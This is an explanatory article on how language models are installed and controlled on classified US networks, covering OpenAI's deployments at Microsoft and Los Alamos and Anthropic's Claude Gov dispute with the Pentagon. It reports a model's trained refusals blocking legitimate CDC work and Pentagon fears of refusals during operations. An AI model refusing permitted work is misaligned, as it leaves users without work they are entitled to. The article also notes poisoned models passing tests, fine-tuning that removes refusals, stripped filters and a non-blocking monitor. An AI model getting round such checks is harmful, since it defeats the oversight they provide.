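# Large language models on classified military networks: government clouds, local copies of the weights, and who controls them

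## How a language model is installed on a classified network

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable models and normally sell access to them over the internet. The customer sends text to the company's servers, which send back an answer. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use the same models on secret material, but that material may not leave the networks that hold it, so the model has to be installed on those networks.

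US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In May 2026 the Pentagon, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among them. Once a copy of a model is on such a network, its developer may be unable to see it, change it or switch it off, and the government may be able to use it in ways the developer never agreed to. How much control each has depends on where the copy runs and who maintains it.

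### Weights, copies and APIs

A finished model has two parts. One is a fairly short program that lays down a sequence of arithmetic, and researchers have published the general design. The other is a huge file of numbers, the weights. The program turns the user's text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by tables of weights, passes the results through simple functions, and repeats this through dozens of layers until it arrives at a probability for every possible next fragment. The weights start out random. Training compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each weight w a little in whichever direction makes the error L smaller:

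w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. After training on trillions of fragments, the numbers hold nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another, including how well it handles Arabic and which requests it tends to refuse.

Producing the weights takes months of work on enormous computing clusters, but running them takes far less hardware. Developers don't disclose the size of their best models, but one with 500 billion weights at one byte each would take up 500 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and one server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips has enough memory to run it.

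Anyone who holds a local copy of the weights can also keep training the model. Fine-tuning applies the same update rule as the original training to a few hundred or a few thousand new examples, at a tiny fraction of the cost. It can teach the model a navy's jargon or make it less likely to refuse requests. The holder can also leave out the developer's filters, because those are separate programs. Without special hardware protections, nothing in the file prevents any of this.

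A customer who uses the model over an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) does not receive a copy of the weights. Prompts go to the developer's servers, where a classifier, a smaller model that scores or blocks text, may check them before the main model computes an answer. The developer can log the exchange, suspend the account, make the classifier stricter overnight or retire the model. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the API, but the training runs on their machines and they can inspect the training examples first.

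A customer that runs its own copy of a model keeps its prompts private, and the model stays as it was when installed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a deployed Claude model does not degrade or change by itself, and that Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. Upgrading the model requires replacing the entire set of weights with a new one.

### Classified networks and government clouds

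The main American network for secret-level military traffic is SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network. Its unclassified counterpart, NIPRNet, connects to the public internet through guarded gateways. SIPRNet is not strictly air-gapped, meaning without any direct connection to the internet, although people often describe classified networks that way. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the Pentagon's cloud security rules, lets secret traffic cross commercial carriers' lines on its way to a data centre and lets some travelling users connect from the internet, provided that they use strong encryption and approved gateways. A model developer's staff still cannot reach the model from an ordinary office.

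The rules are in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). They sort cloud services by impact level, a grade that combines how sensitive the data is with how much harm its loss would cause. The numbering has gaps because the Pentagon has merged some of the original levels.

| Impact level | What the cloud may hold | How users reach it |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and unclassified data of low sensitivity | The internet |
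| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy tells agencies to safeguard | For most military users, a private link from NIPRNet |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified data from national security systems | As IL4, but the service must keep working if the Pentagon cuts NIPRNet off from the internet |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | Private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits |

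DISA's scale stops at the secret level, but the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement also mentioned "IL7", which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

A government cloud is a set of data centres reserved for government work, usually run by a commercial cloud company. At the lower levels it can share much with the company's ordinary business, but at IL6 DISA requires dedicated hardware in a building approved for secrets, physically separate from any customer outside the federal government. DISA also requires the tools that administer the cloud to be inside the closed network. Different federal agencies may still share machines, with software keeping them apart. The building can stand on a military base or on the company's own land, and a shipping container of the company's servers parked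 beside a military data centre would also qualify as on-base. DISA expects the cloud's technology to be an exact or close copy of what the company sells to everyone else.

Azure Government Secret is one such cloud. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes three sites more than 500 miles apart, connected directly to SIPRNet and staffed by security-cleared US citizens.

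A model can run in a cloud and also be a local copy. A cloud is a pool of servers that many users share over a network, whether or not anyone outside can reach it. If OpenAI gives its weights to Microsoft and Microsoft installs them on an isolated secret-level cloud, the model is also a local copy because it runs on machines that OpenAI does not operate.

### From authorisation to use

Authorisation starts with the cloud. Impact levels certify cloud services, and a model is only a software component running inside one, as Anthropic's *Claude for government* tells prospective customers. "An IL6 model" is shorthand for a model on an IL6 cloud.

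A part of the Pentagon must first sponsor the service. An accredited outside assessor then checks it against several sets of security controls, beginning with those of FedRAMP, the civilian government's programme for approving cloud products. DISA reviews the assessor's report, as does the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency if the service is a secret-level cloud in a company's own building. If the result is acceptable, DISA grants a provisional authorisation, which covers only that service, not the company behind it. An AI application sold as a service on another company's authorised cloud needs its own authorisation. Companies that do classified work also need a facility clearance. Anthropic's took 18 months of vetting.

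The developer then gives the weights, and usually the software for running them, to the cloud company or the agency. Large files are usually carried onto a classified network on an approved drive or sent through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data flow in but not out. Staff on the receiving side scan the file for malicious code, because some common formats for storing weights can carry executable instructions. They can also compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the developer's. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but not that the weights were sound when they left the developer.

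The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that cloud companies and the Pentagon run security tests and independent evaluations on every new Claude model before approving it for operations. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work, but it responds to feedback. These tests cover only a sample of a model's behaviour. A poisoned model, one that somebody has deliberately trained to misbehave under a hidden condition, could pass if no tester happened on the condition. Testing is slow even for unclassified use. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that an OpenAI product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon added it to the tools for unclassified work.

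The organisation that will use the model gives the final approval. Its authorising official considers the risk to the organisation's information and accepts it by issuing an authority to operate. Public announcements can come well before this step. When the Pentagon named its eight companies in May 2026, some were still settling contract details, Breaking Defense reported, and the Pentagon gave no date on which their models would be available.

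In daily use, people rarely deal with the model directly. They work through an application that some other company may have built. Claude reached classified networks under a 2024 deal in which the data-analysis contractor Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) operated the software platform and the cloud, according to German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. The application matters a good deal for secrecy. An agency could fine-tune a model on its secret files, but then anyone with access to the model might draw those secrets out with the right prompt, whatever their clearance. Agencies can avoid this with retrieval-augmented generation:

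1. The analyst types a question.
2. The application searches a library that holds only documents this analyst may read.
3. It passes the relevant extracts to the model along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer from them, and many systems delete the exchange when the session ends.

The model's weights never change. If an Iraq analyst asks about agents in China, the answer includes nothing from secret files, because neither the library nor the model contains any on that subject.

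The application also limits what people can do with a model. One unnamed US official complained to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chat platform for unclassified work, has no API, so the official could not build agents on it or connect it to an inbox. The official estimated that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. This is one person's impression, but it shows how the Pentagon can have a model that its staff can use only in limited ways.

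### Where the copy runs

Developers have the most control when the model stays on **their own servers**. Customers then reach it through an API, as described above, which rules it out for secrets. Anthropic states that its own API lacks even FedRAMP authorisation, and sends government customers who need it to Amazon's or Google's clouds. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) considered how a military might build on Microsoft's commercial cloud. They thought the summarising and drafting tools were useful but had severe concerns about operations security.

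In **a government cloud where the developer runs the safeguards**, a cloud company operates the machines and the developer manages the safety stack, meaning the filters, monitoring and staff review around the model as well as the refusals trained into it. At secret level, this work requires people with clearances. DISA requires all administration of an IL6 cloud to run over secret networks, so an engineer cannot adjust a classifier from a laptop at headquarters.

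**A government cloud that the developer cannot enter** may look the same to the user as one that it can. The developer's technical role ends when it delivers the weights, which is how the court described Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security agencies. The cloud company's administrators still have a kind of access that the developer has lost. DISA partly addresses this by requiring that the Pentagon be able to encrypt its stored data with keys that only the Pentagon controls. That encryption does not protect a prompt while the model is processing it, and the rule is meant to protect the Pentagon's data, not to prevent theft of the developer's weights.

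The terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* are "cloud-only", which excludes edge devices. That phrase on its own does not show whether OpenAI can access the cloud.

When the model runs on a government-owned machine, such as a server in an agency's basement or a supercomputer at a national laboratory, no cloud company is involved. The agency's own administrators can copy the weights, retrain the model or run it without filters. The developer is left with its usage policy, which is the contract terms on what the customer may not do, and any visits or reports the contract provides for.

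**An edge device** is a computer in the field, inside a vehicle or a drone, that runs the model itself. Memory and electrical power are scarce there, so engineers use smaller models or store each weight less precisely. The device has to work when its radio link fails, so an outside monitor can't rely on seeing what it does. An enemy may also capture the device and the weights stored on it. To withdraw a model from a fleet of drones, someone has to reach every drone that carries a copy.

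Open-weight models are an exception to this sequence. Anyone may download them, and they can run in any of these places, including a secret-level cloud or a drone. The developer gives up technical control when it publishes the weights, so it loses no further control when the model moves from one host to another. The location still determines which officials and contractors can access the copy. The May 2026 agreements included open models. Breaking Defense quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, calling "open source" a new effort for the department.

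### Five questions for every case

Real deployments mix these arrangements, and a contract can transfer a power from one party to another even if the servers stay where they are. Five questions help show the differences.

1. **Who owns the machines?** It helps to ask who operates them as well, since contractors run some government-owned systems.
2. **Who can copy or alter the weights?** Ability and permission come apart here. A contract may forbid fine-tuning that any administrator could start in an afternoon.
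3. **Who sees the prompts and answers?** Logs count too. Under DISA's rules the Pentagon owns its data, but the cloud company owns the records it creates about how customers use the service, unless the contract provides otherwise.
4. **Who runs the filters?** Trained refusals travel with the weights. Classifiers do not: somebody has to install them, decide what they block, and read what they flag. A filter that only records is much weaker than one that can stop an answer.
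5. **Who decides when the model is replaced or withdrawn?** A developer with no access can refuse to supply the next version but cannot retrieve the present one. The government can then keep an old model for as long as it likes, while the models outside keep improving.

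## OpenAI's models on an isolated Microsoft cloud and a Los Alamos supercomputer

OpenAI's models became available for classified US government work in two ways. In May 2024, Microsoft gave intelligence agencies access to a service based on GPT-4, then among OpenAI's best models, on a cloud that Microsoft ran. A year later, OpenAI took the weights of a newer model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, to run on a government-owned supercomputer.

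### GPT-4 on a closed cloud

The CIA already had a ChatGPT-like tool for unclassified work, but wanted one it could use on intelligence. "There is a race to get generative AI onto intelligence data," Sheetal Patel, a CIA assistant director, told a security conference a few weeks before Microsoft's launch.

Microsoft had been working on the problem since 2022. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the job took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, admitted that his team wasn't sure at first how to do it. Part of the difficulty is that an online model depends on a lot of other software, such as login systems, all of which must also run inside the closed network. The service went live on May 2, 2024. Microsoft said it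 was the first time a major language model had run fully cut off from the internet.

Microsoft put GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud, which users reached over a network open only to the US government. CDO Magazine's *Microsoft Helps Pentagon Leverage GPT-4 in Secret Cloud, Without Internet* (2024) identifies the host as Azure Government Top Secret, which is more restricted than Microsoft's secret-level cloud. The isolation kept out the public and any OpenAI or Microsoft employee working from an ordinary office, but Microsoft was still involved because it had to maintain the cloud.

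Chappell described the model as static, meaning that it could read the files an analyst gave it and use them in an answer, but its weights did not change. He wanted to keep the model "clean". If it learned from one person's questions, he said, it might "then somehow reveal that information".

A static model is less unusual than it sounded at the time, since ChatGPT's weights don't change during a conversation either. With an online service, the risk comes later, because the company may keep conversations and train its next model on them. An air gap prevents this unless somebody carries the conversations out. Inside the gap, the model stays static only by policy, and anyone able to fine-tune the weights could change the model. The system running a static model can also log every prompt, and Chappell did not tell Manson who, if anyone, could read such logs.

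Chappell estimated that about 10,000 people could in theory use the service. The intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it when Microsoft announced it. CDO Magazine named the Pentagon as the user, which may be consistent with Manson's account because several of the 18 US intelligence organisations belong to the Pentagon. The Stack's *Microsoft released an air-gapped LLM for spies* said the launch appeared to fulfil a 2023 promise to preview Microsoft's OpenAI service on its government cloud. All this coverage dates from the launch, so it doesn't show how many people ever got access or which model, if any, has since replaced GPT-4.

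### Carrying o3 to Los Alamos

Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the chip company Nvidia worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory to design and install its supercomputer, Venado, and officials cut the ribbon in April 2024, according to the laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024). Venado contains 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, which each join a conventional processor to an AI accelerator, and in August 2025 it ranked as the world's 19th fastest supercomputer.

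Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, has called Venado "a government computing resource". But a contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. The Pentagon does not own Venado, and its impact levels, which grade cloud services, do not apply to the machine.

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their partnership on January 30, 2025. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or another of its o-series models on Venado. These are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that Venado would move to a classified network and that its researchers would share the machine with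 those at Lawrence Livermore, near San Francisco, and Sandia, in Albuquerque.

They settled on o3, which OpenAI had released to the public in April 2025. The only detailed account of the delivery comes from the journalist Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. He wrote that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. OpenAI and the laboratory left these details out of their own announcements.

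Carrying the weights in briefcases was practical because they fit on a portable drive, and it kept them off any network where somebody might intercept them. Their small size also makes weights easy to steal. Anyone who took the briefcases would have had the model, unless OpenAI had encrypted the drives and kept the key elsewhere. Keating did not report whether it had, or what happened to the drives afterwards.

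The date of Venado's move to the classified network is less certain than the delivery date. On May 8, *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) described the move as still under way and said it had always been the plan. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 after moving "earlier this year". Keating put the move in August.

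If Keating's dates are right, the weights were on Venado for around three months before the machine joined the classified network, and scientists used the model for a wide range of research in the meantime. Installing the weights first makes it easier for engineers to fix problems with the installation, because the computer doesn't yet hold classified data.

Mason said in August that OpenAI's reasoning models had never before served national security work on a government computing resource of this kind. The earlier Microsoft service doesn't contradict this, because it ran GPT-4, which was not a reasoning model, on a company's cloud.

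### What the weapons laboratories use it for

Researchers at the three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use a chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said.

As examples of work on the classified machine, the laboratory cites studying how plutonium ages and ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats. Ageing matters because the United States has not set off a nuclear weapon since 1992. To judge whether old warheads still work, the laboratories rely on simulations, smaller experiments and the records of more than 1,000 past tests. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, also mentioned analysing diagnostic data and planning experiments. Mike Lang, who heads the laboratory's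 National Security AI Office, suggested to Keating that AI could help improve the weapons as well as maintain them, for instance with a high explosive that is safe to drop or parts that are cheaper to make.

Venado also runs physics simulations that have little to do with OpenAI. In these, researchers can, as Grider put it, give a weapon a "disease" and then blow it up a thousand different ways. A language model can write or correct the code for the simulations, propose a design worth simulating and help someone interpret the output, but it does not replace the calculations. Keating wrote that the chatbot now has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear data, but a model on the same network as a file does not necessarily have permission to read it. Some of the laboratory's most sensitive records are still on magnetic tapes, apart from any accessible network.

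The move also cut off several scientific projects that had been using Venado. That is one reason Los Alamos is getting two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. Keating expected both in the summer of 2026, but NNSA (2026) now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

Venado remains in use until then. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a fact sheet from August, lists it among the laboratory's current strengths. To mark one year of its partnership with OpenAI, the laboratory also reported that use of the models on Venado has increased.

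### With and without a cloud company in between

Microsoft ran the 2024 service, so OpenAI and the government both depended on it. An intelligence agency could send prompts to GPT-4, but a cloud customer does not ordinarily get the file of weights. An agency that wanted to copy or retrain the model would have needed Microsoft's cooperation, and Microsoft had its own reasons to guard the weights, since it sells access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI relied on Microsoft to enforce any limits, and Microsoft could in principle stop running the service for the government.

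At Los Alamos, the weights are on the government's own machine, so no cloud company can refuse an improper request on OpenAI's behalf, and the laboratory doesn't need a cloud company's consent to keep the model running. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) described OpenAI and Microsoft as deploying the model together, but neither OpenAI nor Axios explained what Microsoft would contribute. The laboratory did not mention Microsoft when it announced in August that o3 was running. Microsoft may have supplied software or engineers without gaining any lasting control.

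Los Alamos also has ample hardware for changing a model. Retraining all of a model's weights by the usual method takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the computer has to store the size and recent history of each adjustment as well as the weight itself. For a model with 500 billion weights:

500 billion × 16 bytes = 8 terabytes

Each Grace Hopper chip has about 100 gigabytes of fast memory, so about 80 chips could hold all this, with more needed for working space. Venado has 2,560 of these chips. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of o3, but even a model several times this size would leave most of the machine free. Staff at the laboratory may not be permitted to do this, however, and may not have the file in a form that would allow it.

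### What is public about control at Los Alamos

OpenAI and the government have not published their contract. Their announcements describe the partnership's purpose in some detail but include very little about who controls the model.

| Matter | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | The model runs on a government-owned supercomputer | Who can read, copy or fine-tune the file, and whether it is encrypted |
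| Safeguards | OpenAI promised to review use cases and have cleared researchers advise on safety | Who can veto a use, and which refusals and filters are in place |
| Logging | The laboratories report increased use | Who keeps the prompts and answers, and whether OpenAI can see any of them |
| Updates | o3 was running in August 2025 | Whether a newer model has replaced it, and who decides |
| Removal | Nothing | Whether OpenAI can require deletion, and how it would check |

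OpenAI's promise of "careful and selective review of use cases" applied to the laboratories' nuclear security work. The promise is loose, since it would allow a reviewer to approve a project on paper before it starts and never see a prompt. OpenAI did not say whether its approval is binding, or what happens if a project changes after review. Its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon does not answer these questions, because Los Alamos belongs to a different department.

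Developers train their public models to refuse some questions about nuclear and biological weapons, but such questions are part of the work at a weapons laboratory. OpenAI therefore had a reason to supply a more permissive version of o3, or to let the laboratory loosen the ordinary one. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has said whether this happened. OpenAI pointed to earlier work in which the two assessed whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, but that was a test of the models and did not add a safeguard to the laboratory's copy.

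It is also unclear whether anybody has trained o3 on weapons data. Keating described the records of past nuclear tests as "training data" for AI, and the laboratory proposed, in its August 2026 fact sheet, using them to build "frontier-class AI models". Either statement could refer to models that Los Alamos makes itself. Fine-tuning o3 on the records would undo the separation that Chappell wanted for GPT-4. The government would presumably have to classify the altered copy, and OpenAI could not take it back.

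The public record identifies only one model, o3, which the laboratory named. NNSA (2025) wrote only of "o-series" models, and the later report of increased use does not establish which version people are using. If nobody has replaced o3, the laboratories are still using a model from the spring of 2025.

Los Alamos will probably need to remove the weights from Venado within a few years. The laboratory's supercomputers now last about three to five years on average, according to Keating, which would put Venado's retirement between 2027 and 2029. Storage that has held weapons data normally stays under classified rules until it is destroyed, so OpenAI could not simply collect the drives. It would have to take the laboratory's word that the weights were gone, or send an employee with a clearance to watch the drives being destroyed.

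## What Anthropic could see and change in Claude Gov

OpenAI has kept its terms with Los Alamos private, but a lawsuit made much of the equivalent information about Anthropic public. Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic trained for national security agencies, and the Pentagon began using it in March 2025. Early in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what the Pentagon could do with the models, and the government blacklisted the company as a security risk. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the blacklisting. She had to consider what Anthropic could do to a model once it was on a Pentagon system.

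Many of the technical facts in her order come from a written declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it could not interfere, but the government did not contradict Ramasamy, even though the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems and had strong reason to do so. Government lawyers even used his description of the testing in their own argument. The declaration is therefore strong evidence about what Anthropic can't do, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the classified network, which Ramasamy says Anthropic can't see.

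### From Anthropic to the user's screen

Anthropic's technical part ends when it hands over the weights, so other companies bring the model to its users.

Amazon provides the computers. Anthropic sells the Gov models through Bedrock, an Amazon service that hosts AI models and also runs inside Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds. As with Microsoft's GPT-4 service, the customer ordinarily gets the model's answers but not the file of weights. Amazon, like Microsoft, has its own reasons to guard that file. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, lists Amazon's cloud arm as one of two corporate shareholders that each own at least 10% of Anthropic.

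Palantir provides much of what the user sees. Under a November 2024 deal between Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon, Claude went into a Palantir system rated IL6 and hosted on Amazon's cloud, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). Albergotti (2026) reported in *Exclusive / Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that by early 2026 Claude was also available on Amazon's top-secret cloud. He added that a language model usually makes up only 10% to 20% of an application Palantir builds for a customer. For instance, the model might let an officer query a database in plain English, while conventional software does the rest.

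Anthropic won a direct agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, worth up to $200 million over two years, but the Pentagon still used Claude Gov through partners' platforms. Anthropic dealt with Palantir, which dealt with the military. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see any of the prompts, but she did not address how much of them Palantir or Amazon could see.

### Training, which travels with the weights

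The commercial version of Claude has three safeguards: its training, live monitoring of what people ask it, and a usage policy. Claude Gov had some form of each, but only the training could stop the model from answering.

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles on matters such as privacy and avoiding harm. It also trains the model never to help with certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in the parallel case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The effects of this training are stored in the weights, so they were present in every copy.

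Anthropic announced in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that its Claude Gov models refuse less often when they work with classified information. An ordinary model may take a page stamped "secret" for a leak and decline to summarise it, which is sensible on the public internet but doesn't help an intelligence analyst. Anthropic also improved the models' grasp of defence documents, of the languages and dialects that agencies need, and of cybersecurity data. It said that Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but did not explain how it had trained the Claude Gov models or which refusals it had left in place.

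Trained refusals are imprecise, because the model can base them only on the material it is given. If an analyst gives it 300 phone records and asks who is at the centre of the network, the request looks much the same whether the callers are foreign arms dealers or American protesters. Training could therefore do little to enforce one of Anthropic's main conditions, that nobody use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

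Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, refused some prompts from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The court record doesn't include the prompts, but CDC staff would routinely ask questions about dangerous germs that would be suspicious from most other people. When Anthropic heard about the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it, and Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

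The D.C. Circuit took such refusals more seriously, noting that trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. It counted this as support for the Pentagon's fears. The CDC case is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had trained to refuse less, but it does show that an agency may not discover an unwanted refusal until it needs the answer.

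### A monitor that Anthropic could not read

On the commercial service, Anthropic's monitoring software looks for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's much more limited monitor scored prompts for risk and recorded the scores, but it could not block prompts or otherwise affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic had no access to the scores.

Judge Lin did not identify anyone who read the logs. A Pentagon inspector could still use them to look for abuse, but they would be no use to Anthropic, whose staff know best what a suspicious pattern of requests to Claude looks like.

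The military has reasons to keep even numerical scores from a contractor. A burst of high scores at two in the morning could suggest that an operation was under way. But Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, so a lack of clearance doesn't seem to explain why it had no access. The Pentagon could in principle have let a few cleared Anthropic employees review the scores inside the network. That would have revealed some sensitive information, though less than showing them the prompts.

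### A usage policy without enforcement

The partners whose platforms carried Claude Gov agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for it, which by January 2026 was looser than the commercial policy. It allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and carry out some kinds of intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

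A policy like this works best when customers ask first. Albergotti wrote that in 2025, contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies asked to use Anthropic's tools for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and that Anthropic refused to make an exception. If a customer on a classified network didn't ask, Anthropic would probably find out only from a leak, a news report or a partner willing to talk. Even then, its first legal complaint might be against the partner that had agreed to the policy, not against the Pentagon.

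Anthropic and the Pentagon did discuss exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders raised the subject at a meeting on December 4, 2025. By his account, the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of the two remaining red lines. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond the usage policy. A commander would understandably not want to call a software company during an attack, but such a call would have been one of the few ways for Anthropic to learn of a sensitive use before it happened.

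Albergotti thought Anthropic was asking for too much. He argued that the maker of a fighter jet might tell the military that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force, but it doesn't ask for a guarantee that no pilot will ever exceed that limit. The comparison works fairly well for autonomous weapons, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic was also worried about what a capable model would make possible. The company believed that existing law did not account for AI that could watch Americans on such a scale.

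### Why the copy stays fixed

In the March 2026 memo that the Pentagon used to justify the blacklisting, Michael warned that Claude might "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Ramasamy contradicted this in a declaration, stating that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down.

Like the GPT-4 that Microsoft installed, the model doesn't learn from the prompts it answers. Its weights change only if somebody trains it further and installs the result, and Anthropic had no connection that would let it do that. The model's answers can still vary, because chatbots often choose each fragment of text partly at random, and because Palantir could change its application's instructions, or the documents it supplies, without changing the model.

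Anthropic cannot send a patch either, because a model has no faulty lines of code. A fault such as misreading a dialect comes from many weights acting together, and the usual remedy is more training, which changes many weights at once and may disrupt other behavior. Engineers could save space by sending only the differences between the old and new weights, but the result would still be a different model that somebody would have to test.

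According to Judge Lin, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test each new version, including in the scenarios in which the Pentagon intends to use it. These tests are a good way to catch an unwanted refusal like the CDC's before anyone depends on the model. The government gave the court no evidence that the tests would miss a vulnerability, although this does not prove that they would find one. The testers' feedback gives Anthropic some idea of how the model does on the Pentagon's tasks, but only before the Pentagon starts using it.

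The Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so nobody can force a change on it halfway through an operation, but the old version keeps its faults until it is replaced. If Anthropic discovers a trick that gets past Claude's refusals, it can quickly adjust the filters on its own service. The classified copy remains vulnerable until a replacement has been tested or someone inside the network adds a filter.

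The fixed copy did not satisfy Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion. At a hearing in May he said that the Pentagon would need another model within three months and that it would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He had a good point about dependence, because a copy that nobody can alter protects the Pentagon from its supplier only as long as it is content with that copy. Whether Anthropic might tamper with a later version became the main issue in the court fight.

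### The question about the Venezuela raid

In early January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Albergotti reported that officials monitoring the operation had Claude on their screens, though he judged that it played no meaningful role. Anthropic had no way to learn this from the model.

According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic official brought up the raid soon afterwards with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular check-ins. The executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), an unnamed official said that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, "indicating that they might not approve if it was". Fox News reported a similar account. All these reports rely on unnamed officials, who seem to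 have known of the conversation only through Palantir.

Anthropic called the account false and told both outlets that it had not discussed the matter with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Amodei added in a public statement in February that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". These denials do not rule out that somebody asked a question of some kind, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had described its inquiry as routine. The two sides may disagree more about what the question implied than about whether somebody asked it.

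The conversation later became one of the Pentagon's formal grievances. In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. Judge Lin named neither the operation nor the software vendor, but the details match the press reports about Maduro and Palantir. She noted that the government's record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the blacklisting, that Anthropic had no objection. Michael also described the use in his memo as clearly permitted under the existing terms.

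The D.C. Circuit described a more serious event, a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation, which it said left the Department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". The appeals court had its own file of evidence, but "dispute" is a strong word for the facts Judge Lin set out, which were one question followed by an assurance.

On a podcast quoted by Fortune, Michael explained his alarm by asking "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight. An outage could happen, but it would have to come from Amazon's machines, Palantir's software or the network, because Anthropic could not shut the model off. The monitor could not block anything. A refusal was possible, because that behaviour was in the weights. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards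 dispute* (2026) also reported the Pentagon's concern that Claude might unexpectedly block some applications. But the copy would have refused or complied in the same way whatever Anthropic's executives thought of the raid.

Michael also worried, with better reason, that the Pentagon depended on one company and had no alternative ready. That dependence was a reason to find more suppliers, which the Pentagon later did.

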